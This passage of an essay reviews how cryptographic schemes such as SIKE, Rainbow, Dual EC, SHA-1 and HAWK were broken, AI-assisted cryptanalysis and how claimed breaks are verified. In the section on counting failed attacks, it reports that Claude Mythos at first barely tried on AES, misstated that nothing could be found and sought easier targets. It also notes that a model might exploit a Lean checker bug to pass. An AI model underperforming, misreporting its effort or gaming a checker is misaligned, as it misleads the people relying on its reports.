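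Rainbow's designers could have chosen larger parameters to resist the attack, but the scheme would then have lost much of its advantage over UOV. NIST did not standardise Rainbow.

### SIKE

SIKE lasted even longer. NIST advanced it to the fourth round on 5 July 2022, and Castryck and Decru published an attack on it before the end of the month.

SIKE uses elliptic curves, whose points can be added by a geometric rule. Maps called isogenies lead from one curve to another while preserving this addition, and they connect a vast number of curves into a network. A user starts from a public curve, takes a secret series of steps through the network and publishes the curve she reaches. An attacker who knows only the two curves seems to need an enormous search to find the path between them.

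But two users also have to combine their secret paths to reach a shared key, so each publishes where her path takes two agreed points on the starting curve. Christophe Petit had shown in 2017 that this extra information could reveal the key in some variants of the scheme, but his method did not work against SIKE.

Castryck and Decru based their attack on a 1997 theorem by the number theorist Ernst Kani about surfaces made by combining two elliptic curves. The theorem had nothing to do with cryptography. The attacker guesses one step of the secret path and uses the published points to construct a map from such a surface to another. The new surface separates into two elliptic curves if the guess is right, and almost certainly does not if it is wrong.

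In the smallest full-size version of SIKE, the secret path has 137 steps with three choices at each. That makes

3^137, or about 2^217,

possible paths. But an attacker who can check each step separately needs only about 3 × 137 = 411 tests. (The real attack has to guess the first few steps together.) The designer of the repeating XOR cipher made the same kind of mistake when he multiplied possibilities that an attacker could add.

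Castryck and Decru later cut the running time for a key of this size from an hour to about ten minutes on one processor core. Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale found a similar attack independently. Within a year, Decru and Sabrina Kunzweiler broke a version of SIKE that was meant to be as strong as AES with a 256-bit key in 11 seconds, so longer keys would not have made SIKE secure.

The method behind SIKE had been public since 2011, and its supporters had cited this decade of survival as evidence that it was secure. The theorem used to break it was older than the scheme, but few of the cryptographers who had studied SIKE for years knew that part of geometry. A competition mostly attracts people who already attack ciphers, and they can all lack the same knowledge.

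### Attention, speed and judgement

Bernstein gives several reasons why competitions pass flawed schemes, including the shortage of cryptanalysts mentioned earlier. The European eSTREAM project, for example, spent more than three years choosing eight stream ciphers. Soon after it announced them in 2008, researchers broke one, F-FCSR, using 13 megabytes of the cipher's output, and eSTREAM removed it within five months.

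A competition's rules can also lead cryptanalysts to focus on the wrong attacks. NIST wanted schemes that would resist quantum computers, yet Bernstein points out that none of the breaks in his count used a quantum attack. NIST required breaking a scheme to be at least as hard as finding an AES key, which takes roughly 2^128 operations on an ordinary computer and 2^64 on a quantum one. For most submissions, the best known attacks were closer to beating the first figure than the second, so cryptanalysts had more reason to work on non-quantum attacks.

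Competitions may favour speed over security because speed is easier to measure. NIST praised the cautious design of FrodoKEM, a post-quantum encryption scheme, but postponed standardising it because it was slower and had larger keys than its rivals. Bernstein worries that a competition that picks the fastest unbroken entry may tend to pick one that can be broken but hasn't been yet.

He describes the risk with a simple model. Let p(M) be the chance that someone publicly breaks a new scheme within M months, and p(∞) the chance that anyone ever does. If a competition chooses at random among the schemes that survive for 36 months, its winner can be broken with probability

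[p(∞) − p(36)] / [1 − p(36)].

Suppose attackers break 100 of 1,000 schemes in the first three years and ten more over the next twelve. The winner then has at least a 10/900, or 1.1%, chance of failing. Bernstein finds it odd that cryptographers accept this risk while taking care to avoid weak keys that occur once in 2^64 keys. Attackers have already broken 25% of the post-quantum submissions that survived the first round, although these had survived for about a year rather than three.

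The judges of a competition can also make mistakes. Rijndael's designers and NIST both wrongly stated that table lookups, which most AES programs used, were not vulnerable to timing attacks. A processor fetches recently used table entries faster than others, and the entries that AES uses depend on the key. Bernstein and others later recovered AES keys by measuring how long encryption took. The weakness was in the programs rather than the cipher, and extra rounds would not have prevented it.

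Bernstein also complains that outsiders cannot check how NIST chose. In its report on the first post-quantum round, NIST described the strengths of the selected schemes but did not say how much weight it gave each strength. It also gave no specific reasons for dropping 17 unbroken submissions. This was less transparent than the AES competition, where critics could at least see which arguments had been decisive.

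### Are late breaks a success?

Defenders of the process reply that it exists to find flaws, so a break before standardisation is a success. Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, makes this argument about HAWK, a signature scheme whose designers withdrew it after Anthropic's model found an attack. Liu (2025), writing for NIST in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, encouraged people to attack the candidates and look for errors in their security proofs.

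The record partly supports this reply. None of the 33 broken schemes has become a NIST standard, but if NIST had standardised its favourites in 2018, some of them would have failed in use.

However, NIST was also lucky with the timing. Beullens broke Rainbow only five months before NIST announced its choices. If he had needed another year, NIST might have chosen Rainbow. Researchers broke SIKE weeks after NIST had called it an attractive candidate. Attackers were still finding fatal flaws in the fifth year, so there are probably more to find.

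The survival of the four chosen schemes does not prove much yet either. Even if half of all such schemes were flawed, four picked at random would all be sound one time in 16. Bernstein notes that any process that rejects schemes known to be broken has a perfect record on the day of selection, and that only later attacks can show how good the choice was.

Two of the published standards, ML-KEM (based on Kyber) and ML-DSA, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Bernstein's blog post *Understanding lattice risks* (cr.yp.to, 2026) cites a 2010 paper that estimated that breaking a 256-dimensional lattice scheme would take about 2^150 operations. Better attacks have since brought the figure far below that. Papers from October 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 each claim to save attackers a few more bits. Jungco (2026), in *Claude Finds a Theoretical Post-Quantum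 Attack*, reports a quantum attack on lattice cryptography but adds that NIST's current standards hold.

None of this shows that ML-KEM is insecure, and its larger versions have some margin against better attacks. But users can protect themselves against a break with little extra computation. The cr.yp.to blog recommends combining each post-quantum scheme with an older elliptic-curve one, so that an attacker has to break both. Google and Cloudflare did this when they tested SIKE on real internet traffic in 2019, so Castryck and Decru's attack alone would not have exposed that traffic.

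### A standard without a competition

Standards bodies can do worse without competitions, so a high failure rate among entries is not a reason to avoid holding one. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods of generating random numbers, which programs need to make keys. NIST had not held a competition, and the NSA had proposed one of the methods, Dual EC DRBG.

Dual EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. The generator keeps a secret number s. It outputs most of the digits of the point sQ, and it computes its next secret number from sP. Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number e such that P = eQ. He can guess the few missing digits of the output, reconstruct sQ and multiply it by e:

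e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP.

Someone who knows e can find the generator's next secret number by trying at most 65,536 possibilities, because the generator drops only 16 bits from each output. With that number, he can compute all later output, including any keys. Nobody else can easily work out e from P and Q.

Researchers reported in 2006 that Dual EC's output was not quite random. In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, both then at Microsoft, showed publicly that the points could conceal a back door of this kind. NIST did not explain where the points had come from, and it kept Dual EC in the standard. It did not advise against using Dual EC until September 2013, after newspapers reported on the NSA's efforts to weaken standards, and it removed Dual EC the next year.

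Public scrutiny exposed the problem with Dual EC within about a year, but outsiders could not make NIST act. In a competition, rivals would have had good reason to press the objection, and NIST would have had to explain why it preferred Dual EC to other entries. Dual EC was also about a thousand times slower than the alternatives, so a competition's emphasis on speed, which worries Bernstein, would probably have eliminated it.

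In 2014 NIST's advisory board, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, worked with outside experts to review what had gone wrong. It strongly encouraged NIST to develop standards through open competitions where appropriate. It also said NIST needed more cryptographers of its own so that it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary.

Intelligence agencies can still influence public competitions. DES came from a public call for designs, and a declassified internal history of the NSA describes a larger role for the agency than the Senate committee reported in 1978. According to the history, the NSA worked with IBM on the design and tried to cut the key to 48 bits before they compromised on 56. NSA staff had asked whether a cipher could be strong enough to stop most attackers yet weak enough for the agency to break at great expense.

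### The search for more signatures

NIST is now running a second post-quantum process, for signatures only. According to PKI Consortium's *Update on the NIST standardization of additional signature schemes* (2025), the main aim is to find general-purpose schemes that do not rely on the kind of lattice behind ML-DSA and Falcon, so that one new attack cannot defeat most of NIST's standards. NIST is also interested in short signatures that are quick to check.

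NIST received 50 submissions of additional signature schemes by June 2023. It accepted 40 and kept 14 of those in October 2024, then advanced nine to a third round in May 2026 (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2026). NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* page, updated in October 2026, lists HAWK as withdrawn, which leaves eight. NIST plans to discuss the candidates at a conference in 2027, according to Executive Gov.

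Several of the eight are related to the schemes that failed in 2022. They include UOV and three schemes derived from it, and Beullens is on the teams behind UOV and one of those three, MAYO. SQIsign uses isogenies, but it does not publish the points that allowed attackers to recover SIKE's keys. Its team includes Petit and Maino, and its current version relies on the same geometry that Castryck and Decru used to break SIKE.

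## How long must a scheme survive attack before it can be relied on?

Nobody has fixed how many years of attack a scheme must survive, but cryptographers usually wait several before relying on a new primitive. Schneier has justified this wait with a saying he attributes to the NSA: "Attacks always get better; they never get worse." Daemen and Rijmen submitted Rijndael, which became AES, in 1998, and the US government did not approve AES for classified information until 2003. When NIST chose nine signature schemes for its third round in May 2026, cryptographers had been able to attack them for nearly three years.

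The saying is almost true by definition. The known difficulty of breaking a scheme is the amount of work required by whichever published attack takes the least work, so a new attack can lower that amount but can't raise it. The amount rises only when someone finds a mistake. In 2009, for example, researchers in Australia withdrew their claim that they could defeat the hash function SHA-1 with 2^52 operations. But we can't tell from the saying how fast the amount will fall.

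### SHA-1 and MD5

NIST published SHA-1 in 1995. Its fingerprints have 160 bits, so anyone can find a collision (two inputs with the same fingerprint) by computing about 2^80 hashes. In February 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced a method that needed about 2^69, roughly 2,000 times fewer. Bruce Schneier thought this was barely feasible. He quoted an NSA saying, "Attacks always get better; they never get worse," and told people to start moving to other hash functions.

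| Date | Result | Hash computations | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2005 | First theoretical attack | 2^69 | Not carried out |
| August 2005 | Improved theoretical attack | 2^63 | Not carried out |
| February 2017 | First public collision | 2^63.1 | About $110,000 for the main phase |
| January 2020 | Cheaper collision attack | 2^61.2 | About $11,000 (estimate) |
| January 2020 | First chosen-prefix collision | 2^63.4 | About $45,000 (estimate); the team paid $75,000 |

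Marc Stevens and colleagues in Amsterdam and at Google produced the 2017 collision, two different PDF files. Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin produced the 2020 results. In a chosen-prefix collision, the attacker picks two different beginnings, such as two people's names, and computes endings that make the fingerprints match. Leurent and Peyrin made two PGP keys this way, so that a signature vouching for one person's key also vouched for the other's.

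In 2012 Schneier published a forecast by Jesse Walker of Intel, who assumed that computers would get cheaper but that the attack would stay the same. Walker expected a collision to cost about $700,000 in 2015, $173,000 in 2018 and $43,000 in 2021. His forecast was roughly right for 2017. But by 2020 a collision cost about a quarter of his figure for 2021, because the attack had also improved.

SHA-1's users had twelve years between the first warning and the first collision, and many of them replaced it in that time. NIST told US agencies to stop signing with SHA-1 after 2013, and Chrome stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates from websites a few weeks before Stevens and his colleagues announced the collision.

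Users of an older hash function, MD5, had a similar warning and largely ignored it. Ronald Rivest published MD5 in 1992. In 1996 Hans Dobbertin found a collision in its central component, and RSA's laboratory advised against using MD5 in new products that needed to resist collisions. Wang and her colleagues found collisions in the full function in 2004. Some companies that issue website certificates were still signing them with MD5 in 2008. That year, a team including Stevens used about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles to obtain a certificate that would have let them impersonate any secure website. They gave it a past expiry date to prevent misuse.

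In 2012, researchers discovered Flame, a piece of spyware disguised as a Windows update. Its makers had used an MD5 collision to forge a Microsoft signature, and Stevens found that nobody had published their collision attack. The fastest published attack is therefore only an upper limit on the work needed to break a scheme, because some attackers keep better attacks secret.

### Schemes that lasted

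SHA-1 was almost ten years old when Wang and her colleagues announced their attack, and MD5 was twelve when its first full collision appeared. The method behind SIKE was broken after eleven years, and Rainbow after seventeen. A rule that declared schemes safe after ten years would have approved all of these except SHA-1, whose attack came only a few months before the ten years were up.

AES, by contrast, has held up in the 28 years since Daemen and Rijmen submitted it. In 2011 Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger found an attack on full AES with a 128-bit key. It takes about 2^126 operations, roughly a quarter of the work of trying every key, so it is technically a break but gives an attacker almost no help.

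Skipjack's history is harder to interpret. The NSA had finished the cipher years before publishing it in June 1998. Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir attacked 31 of its 32 rounds. They found a difference between two messages that can never turn into a certain other difference after 24 rounds, and they ruled out every key that would imply it had. Their attack was only slightly faster than trying all 2^80 keys. But a margin of one round in 32 is very thin, and outsiders had no hint of it while the cipher was secret.

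No known attack reaches Skipjack's last round. A thin security margin is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't mean a cipher will be broken. But cryptographers also lost much of their reason to attack Skipjack, because NIST stopped allowing it for new encryption after 2010. Its 80-bit key was too short.

### HAWK

HAWK, the signature scheme that dropped out of NIST's current process, is a clearer test of whether survival should be measured in years. It passed the first round in October 2024 after over a year of evaluation (Moody, *Announcement of the Onarmp Round 2 Candidates*, 2024) and the second in May 2026 after another 18 months (NIST, *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026). Its designers wrote in the specification that their cryptanalysis "gives us confidence in the robustness of our parameters".

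In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, using about $100,000 of computing. HAWK's designers had known about the attack since June, and they withdrew the scheme on 29 July, the day after the report was published, according to *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026).

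HAWK uses the simplest lattice, the grid of points with whole-number coordinates, in 1,024 or 2,048 dimensions. The public key gives the lengths of a set of vectors that generate the grid, and the angles between them, but hides the directions of the grid's axes. Anyone who finds the axes can forge signatures. The axes are the grid's shortest vectors, and finding short vectors becomes exponentially harder as the number of dimensions grows. An attacker would therefore gain a great deal by moving the search to a lattice with fewer dimensions.

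In 2025 van Gent and Pulles, in *HAWK*, a paper subtitled "Having Automorphisms Weakens Key", showed how a symmetry would let him do this. An automorphism is a symmetry of the lattice, a transformation that moves its points onto one another without changing any lengths. On an ordinary square grid, one symmetry swaps the coordinates:

(x, y) → (y, x).

The points (a, a) stay in place, and the points (a, −a) move to (−a, a). Each set is a one-dimensional lattice containing a vector only √2 times as long as the grid's shortest. Similarly, an attacker who knows a suitable symmetry of HAWK's lattice can find a smaller lattice inside it, with at most half the dimensions and a very short vector that reveals the key.

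Anyone can compute a few symmetries from a HAWK public key, such as reversing every vector, but these don't help an attacker. Van Gent and Pulles proved that knowing any other symmetry would at least halve HAWK's security level in bits. They did not know of one, and wrote that their work did not affect HAWK's security. They viewed the theorem "as evidence that computing non-trivial automorphisms is hard", since otherwise HAWK's underlying problem would be easier than people thought, though they conceded that it might well be.

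Pulles, one of HAWK's designers, helped publish half of the attack a year before anyone completed it. He and van Gent took the theorem as mildly reassuring. That was a reasonable inference for someone who already believed HAWK was secure, but someone who doubted it could have treated the same theorem as a plan of attack.

### The missing symmetry

Mythos found the symmetry in the number system that HAWK uses to keep its keys short. The entries of a HAWK key are polynomials in a symbol z, with n whole-number coefficients and the rule that z^n = −1. Replacing z by −z changes the sign of every odd power, so 3 + 2z + 5z² becomes 3 − 2z + 5z². With τ for this replacement and B for the secret key, which is a 2 × 2 matrix of polynomials, the attack looks for

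V = B^(−1) τ(B).

V measures how the secret key differs from its sign-changed copy. The attacker does not know B, but he can use the public key to compute the coefficients of a set of linear equations that V satisfies. The whole-number solutions of these equations form a lattice with n dimensions instead of 2n, and V is one of its shortest vectors.

Once the attacker has V, the rule "apply τ, then multiply by V" gives him the symmetry he needs. Using it twice returns every vector to where it started, because

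V τ(V) = B^(−1) τ(B) × τ(B)^(−1) B = 1.

The method of van Gent and Pulles then leads to a working key. Straznickas and Weis (2026) proved in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* that no step requires a search for shortest vectors in more than n/2 + 1 dimensions. For HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions proposed for use, that means 257 dimensions, while the designers had expected attackers to need 452.

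| Version | Designers' estimate | Cost by the proven method | Estimate for a faster, unproven method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | at most 2^108 | about 2^81 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | at most 2^182 | about 2^146.5 |

These figures count elementary logic operations. Straznickas and Weis did not attempt either version, but they recovered keys for HAWK-256, a weakened version that the designers offered as a challenge, within a few hours on one 96-core server. The number of operations for a single search in HAWK-256 fell from about 2^62 to 2^38. Anthropic's blog post gives 2^64 and 2^38 for recovering the whole key, but PostQuantum reports in *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) that it could not find those figures in the paper. Anthropic's post also says that the attack cuts HAWK's key strength in half. That fits the faster method, while the proven one removes 28%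 of the bits from HAWK-512 and 37% from HAWK-1024.

The designers could have restored the old security level by roughly doubling the size of the keys, but small keys were one of HAWK's main advantages. The attack does not work on Falcon, and *Beyond LWE* (2026) notes that it exploits HAWK's special number system rather than a weakness in the general problem of recognising a rotated lattice.

### What the years had contained

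NIST's calendar shows how long HAWK was available for attack, but not how many people attacked it or for how many hours. In the second round, a small number of experts divided their attention among 14 candidates, including HAWK.

In 2024 Hengyi Luo and colleagues found a symmetry that defeated the original form of the assumption behind HAWK's security proof, and the designers changed the assumption. Other cryptographers found fast attacks on close relatives of the problem of recovering a HAWK key, and Pulles wrote in slides on this work that HAWK had "dodged two bullets". The attacks failed on HAWK only because its number system cannot be embedded in the real numbers.

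Straznickas and Weis wrote that every earlier attack of this kind they knew of had used the same symmetry of the number system, complex conjugation. Nobody had published an attack using τ. In its second-round report, NIST had encouraged people to examine this part of HAWK, but noted that earlier techniques did not seem to apply to it. On his blog Cryptography Engineering, the cryptographer Matthew Green found it particularly concerning that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. It combined known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. He thinks too few people have ever worked on the problems behind public-key schemes, even old ones such as RSA, for anyone to be sure that no good attacks remain.

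Mythos did not need a huge amount of computing either. At Schneier's 1998 rate of $125 an hour, $100,000 would have paid for 800 hours of a cryptanalyst's time, less than his team spent analysing Twofish. The person directing the work had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices. Several copies of the model worked at once, so the total labour was more than the 60 hours.

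Others were making progress against HAWK at about the same time. PostQuantum reports that an anonymous preprint dated 17 July described a different and weaker attack, which Luo later attributed to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 working with little human guidance. *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk* (Mureau and Pellet-Mary, 2026), by two academics at Bordeaux, described another way to shrink the problem. More people may have studied HAWK after its promotion to the third round in May, but the attackers had also become more capable. In an August talk, *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), Markku-Juhani Saarinen said that the leap in models' ability had been sudden. Anthropic writes that only a year earlier its models could not break even the most basic ciphers. HAWK's survival until 2025 was therefore weak evidence that it could withstand the attackers it would face in 2026.

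### Seven rounds of AES

Anthropic spent a similar amount on AES and achieved much less. Attackers had reached seven of the ten rounds of AES with a 128-bit key by 2000, and since then they have only made the seven-round attack more efficient. The best version dated from 2013 and took about 2^99 operations.

In that attack, the attacker first computes a huge table of the patterns that the middle rounds can produce. He then guesses the key bytes he needs to work through the outer rounds at both ends of the cipher, computes a fingerprint of the result, and looks it up in the table. A match suggests that the guess was right. The 2013 attack required guessing nine key bytes. Mythos found a fingerprint that doesn't depend on one of those bytes, so the attacker can skip that guess and do 1/256 as many lookups. The new fingerprint took longer to compute, and Mythos needed several more shortcuts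 to keep most of the gain.

PostQuantum gives the new running time as between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4 operations, about 200 to 800 times faster than before. But the attacker still needs encryptions of 2^105 messages of his choice. A device that encrypted a billion blocks a second would take more than a quadrillion years to supply them. A variant that uses less data and more computing takes about 2^96.3 operations, only six or seven times faster than the 2013 attack, and neither version reaches the full ten rounds.

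The model did far better against LEA, a block cipher for small devices that is also an international standard. Anthropic reports that the best earlier attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 operations. Mythos recovered keys in under an hour on a desktop computer, using fewer than 2^30 messages. The results are preliminary, and the full cipher remains unbroken.

LEA appeared in 2013, so both it and AES had been public for more than a decade. Cryptanalysts had worked much harder on AES, and less remained for a new attacker to find. The ciphers also differ in design, so the comparison is not controlled, but it fits the view that a scheme's safety record depends on how much work people have put into attacking it rather than on its age.

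### Counting failed attacks

Users would therefore learn more from the effort and skill behind failed attacks than from a scheme's age. To do so, they need a record of the attempts. NIST did something similar when it rated how deeply cryptographers had analysed each SHA-3 finalist. But researchers seldom publish attacks that achieve nothing, so most of this information is lost.

Chris Peikert, a lattice cryptographer at the University of Michigan, argued in November 2026 that AI laboratories should publish their unsuccessful attempts. According to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*, he also wanted university researchers to be able to try the laboratories' best models with an adequate computing budget. He thought the present uncertainty "muddies decisions about which schemes to trust" and might lead people to abandon sound schemes. Vinod Vaikuntanathan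 of MIT told NPR, in *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), that only attacks by people with the strongest tools would make cryptographers trust their schemes more.

A failed attack by an AI model is hard to weigh as evidence that a scheme is secure. Mythos at first refused to work seriously on AES. It reported that it had found nothing "because there's nothing easy to find", and twice it tried to switch to easier attacks or a different cipher. If Anthropic's researcher had stopped there and published the result, readers would have counted it as a failed attack by one of the world's strongest models, although the model had barely tried. During the work on HAWK, one copy of the model rejected the decisive idea as infeasible, and the attack succeeded only because a second copy was pursuing the same idea.

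The number of attempts can also mislead. Olejnik writes in *AI grinding* that with AI the hard part of cryptanalysis is no longer getting ideas but "getting rid of bad ideas". A laboratory could truthfully report that a scheme had resisted a million attack ideas when most of them were worthless. Repeated runs of one model may miss the same attacks, and zkSecurity, a security auditing firm, warns on its news page that checks meant to be independent are less so when they share models.

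A laboratory could answer much of this by also reporting how the same model, with the same instructions and budget, does on schemes with known flaws. *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2026) describes a collection of such schemes called CryptanalysisBench. Models broke between 65% and 86% of those with known practical breaks. If 60% of new designs have a flaw and a model would find 65% of flaws, its failure to find one lowers the chance of a flaw to 34%. If it would find 86%, the chance falls to 17%. For a new scheme, both of these chances are probably too low, because a flaw that experts have missed is likely to be harder to find, and the models' training data may have included the published attacks.

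Readers would still need to know that somebody had tried to break the scheme. In late November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that OpenAI's chief research officer had told staff to stop using its models on problems that might break cryptography. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* adds that some of this work continues on a need-to-know basis. If OpenAI announces no attack on a scheme, outsiders cannot tell whether it never tried its models on the scheme, tried and failed, or succeeded in secret.

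Elapsed time still matters somewhat, because it gives people a chance to invent new methods and train better models. However hard people attacked a scheme in 1975, they would not have used linear cryptanalysis, and nobody in 2024 could have used Mythos. But waiting makes a scheme more trustworthy only if capable attackers keep trying new methods against it.

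## Who checks a claim that a scheme has been broken?

An attacker can be wrong about an attack, just as a designer can be wrong about a scheme. If the attack runs on a laptop, other people can quickly test it. But an attack on a post-quantum scheme may need a large quantum computer, which nobody has built. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that Keegan Ryan, an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits, told the Wall Street Journal that such findings are hard to verify for this reason. The attacker can publish only an argument in which he has found no mistake, which gives much the same assurance as a designer's failure to break his own cipher.

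### Three claims against lattices

On 10 April 2024 Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University posted a 63-page paper describing a quantum algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices. Schneier on Security's *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* explains that the algorithm would have defeated nearly all lattice schemes for computing on encrypted data and come much closer to breaking the schemes NIST had chosen. The first eight of its nine steps prepared a quantum state, and the ninth was supposed to extract the answer from a repeating pattern that Chen mistakenly believed the state had.

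Hongxun Wu of Berkeley and Thomas Vidick of the Weizmann Institute independently found the mistake eight days after Chen posted the paper, and Chen withdrew the claim. Schneier could not follow all the details and guessed that only a few cryptographers could. At a panel that May, the cryptographer Tal Rabin said the eight-day wait had spurred people to test NIST's candidates harder, according to TechTarget's *RSAC panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography* (2024).

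On 17 May 2026, in the last part of a four-part series, Ming-Xing Luo of Southwest Jiaotong University claimed that a quantum computer with about 1,400 error-corrected qubits could break ML-KEM, Falcon, HAWK and other lattice schemes. In *A New Paper Claims to Break ML-KEM, Falcon, Hawk, and NTRU*, Ivezic (2026) lists the errors that he and the cryptographer Jasmine Sandler found. For instance, by Luo's own formula, one part of the computation needs nearly three million qubits.

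The worst error is easy to check. An ML-KEM public key consists of a matrix A and a vector t, which the user computes from A and her secret. Luo's attack puts both into a larger matrix and works from its determinant. But t has no effect on the determinant, just as b has no effect on the determinant of a matrix with rows (a, b) and (0, d):

ad − 0 × b = ad.

Two keys with the same A and different secrets therefore give the attack the same input, so its output cannot reveal either secret. Daniel Apon, a former NIST cryptographer, confirmed this by 25 May, eight days after Luo's announcement. Thomas Espitau, who had co-written a paper that Luo cited, said that Luo had misreported its result. Ivezic had found no formal rebuttal by then and thought the series contained some new ideas. But Luo would need to attack a different quantity to support the claim against ML-KEM.

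Daniel Simon of Amazon Web Services was much harder to dismiss, because his work on quantum algorithms in the 1990s had led Peter Shor to the method by which a quantum computer could factor RSA keys. In August 2026 Simon claimed to have found a fast quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem. fprox (2026), in *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?*, notes that an online archive posted the draft on 6 August, apparently without peer review.

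In this problem, the solver receives many quantum states, each combining two numbers that differ by the same secret amount. Measuring a state yields one of its numbers at random and destroys the other, so the solver has to process many states together before measuring them. Oded Regev had shown in 2004 that a fast method for finding the secret would also solve certain lattice problems.

*Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (Ivezic, 2026) records the checking almost day by day. Bernstein, Apon, Simon and others discussed the proof on a public chat server. Apon found a gap in one step and thought he could repair it, but got stuck. On 10 August he declared the step false. Simon defended it in a revised draft the next day, and Apon replied that night with a one-page counterexample.

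Apon had shown that the proof failed, which left open whether the algorithm worked for a reason Simon had not proved. By 15 August Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry had shown that it does not work. The algorithm attaches a random number, called a label, to each quantum state, and after its third step it uses only about the first third of each label's binary digits. Gupte and her colleagues proved that the algorithm needs the digits it discards. For an n-bit secret s, any algorithm of this type that keeps so few digits can guess the last bit of s only slightly better than a coin toss, with an advantage of about 2^(−n/3), apart from a smaller factor.

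Ragavan had advised Simon on the draft, which cites private communication from Ragavan. Simon responded to the refutation in a note on 7 October and posted a revised version the next day. Gupte and her colleagues had not withdrawn their result by 11 October. They knew of no repair that would overcome it, but did not claim that none exists.

Luo had published nothing on lattice cryptography before, while Simon had helped to found quantum cryptanalysis, so an attacker's reputation is a poor guide to whether his attack works. These three cases don't show how often such claims fail, because the attacks on Rainbow and SIKE held up. Experts also won't refute every mistaken claim within nine days. They dropped other work to read these papers because so much depends on lattices, and would have had little reason to do so for an obscure scheme.

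### What an attacker can show

An attacker's best evidence is a recovered key for the full scheme, because anyone can check it without understanding the attack. A sceptic can create a key pair, publish the public key, and ask the attacker to sign a message the sceptic chooses. If the ordinary verification program accepts the signature, the attack works, and the attacker does not have to reveal the method.

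A demonstration on a small or weakened version comes next. Anthropic's attack on HAWK-256 was one, and readers had to trust a calculation to extend it to the full versions. But even a tiny demonstration proves that the steps work together. Luo could have tried his quantum attack on cases small enough for an ordinary computer, and he would probably have noticed that changing the secret did not change the answer. Instead he ran 100,000 simulations of a statistical model of the attack, which could not expose the error.

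A computer-checked proof can cover schemes of every size, so it is better than a demonstration for establishing how the computation an attack needs grows. However, it gives no direct evidence that a program recovers keys. An argument on paper is the weakest evidence, especially if its author only sketches the proofs, as Simon did for several of his.

The improved attack on seven rounds of AES began as an argument on paper that nobody could test at full scale. Coin Insider reports that Claude developed it in about a week, and that two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident that it was correct. If they worked on it full-time, checking one week of the model's work took almost eight weeks of expert labour. A laboratory that produced one such attack a week would need nearly eight people to check them.

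### What a proof in Lean settles

Mathematicians hope to save some of that labour with Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs so that a computer can check every step. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms in the file. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor warn in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that the theorem may still not mean what its author thinks it means.

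Suppose an attacker proves in Lean that some algorithm finds every ML-KEM key. If his definition of an algorithm sets no limit on running time, the theorem is true but useless as evidence of a break, because an algorithm that tries every key would satisfy it. Someone has to read the definitions and check that they match the paper's claim. When the Lean community (2024) discussed formalising Chen's paper, one participant thought the hardest part might be showing that the algorithm's non-quantum steps run fast enough. Another said Lean was not equipped for reasoning about algorithms. Two years later, Gupte and her colleagues released Lean code with their refutation of Simon.

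AI models now write much of this code, so readers have more to check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, discusses 722 papers that OpenAI released in October, about 45% of them with Lean code. It says that readers need to test AI-written code before relying on it, and that in many cases nobody had yet done so systematically. The part of Lean that checks proofs has also had a bug, and a model rewarded for passing the check might exploit such a bug.

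The comparison is easiest when the theorem is famous. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had developed with Claude. The Lean version of the proof has about 17 million lines, yet the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The library already contained a statement of the hypothesis, so they could use software to confirm that Alpöge had proved that statement.

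Even then, the steps may differ from what a reader expects. Asher (2026) found in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* that an AI-written proof reached the standard theorem, but that some intermediate results were narrower than those in the papers it followed. That does not matter to readers who care only about the final theorem. But with a new attack, the final theorem is also new, so no library contains an agreed version to compare it with.

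### Anthropic's lattice papers

On 16 November 2026, Anthropic privately sent results on lattices to several outside cryptographers. Some of these cryptographers belonged to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 researchers who assess reported breaks and advise on how to disclose them. Anthropic published four papers on 30 November, and CIRG released its assessment the same day.

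The main paper describes a quantum attack on some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Both standards use structured lattices, which they build from polynomials with n coefficients because this makes keys smaller and computation faster. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the cost of the attack grows roughly as

n^(c × log n)

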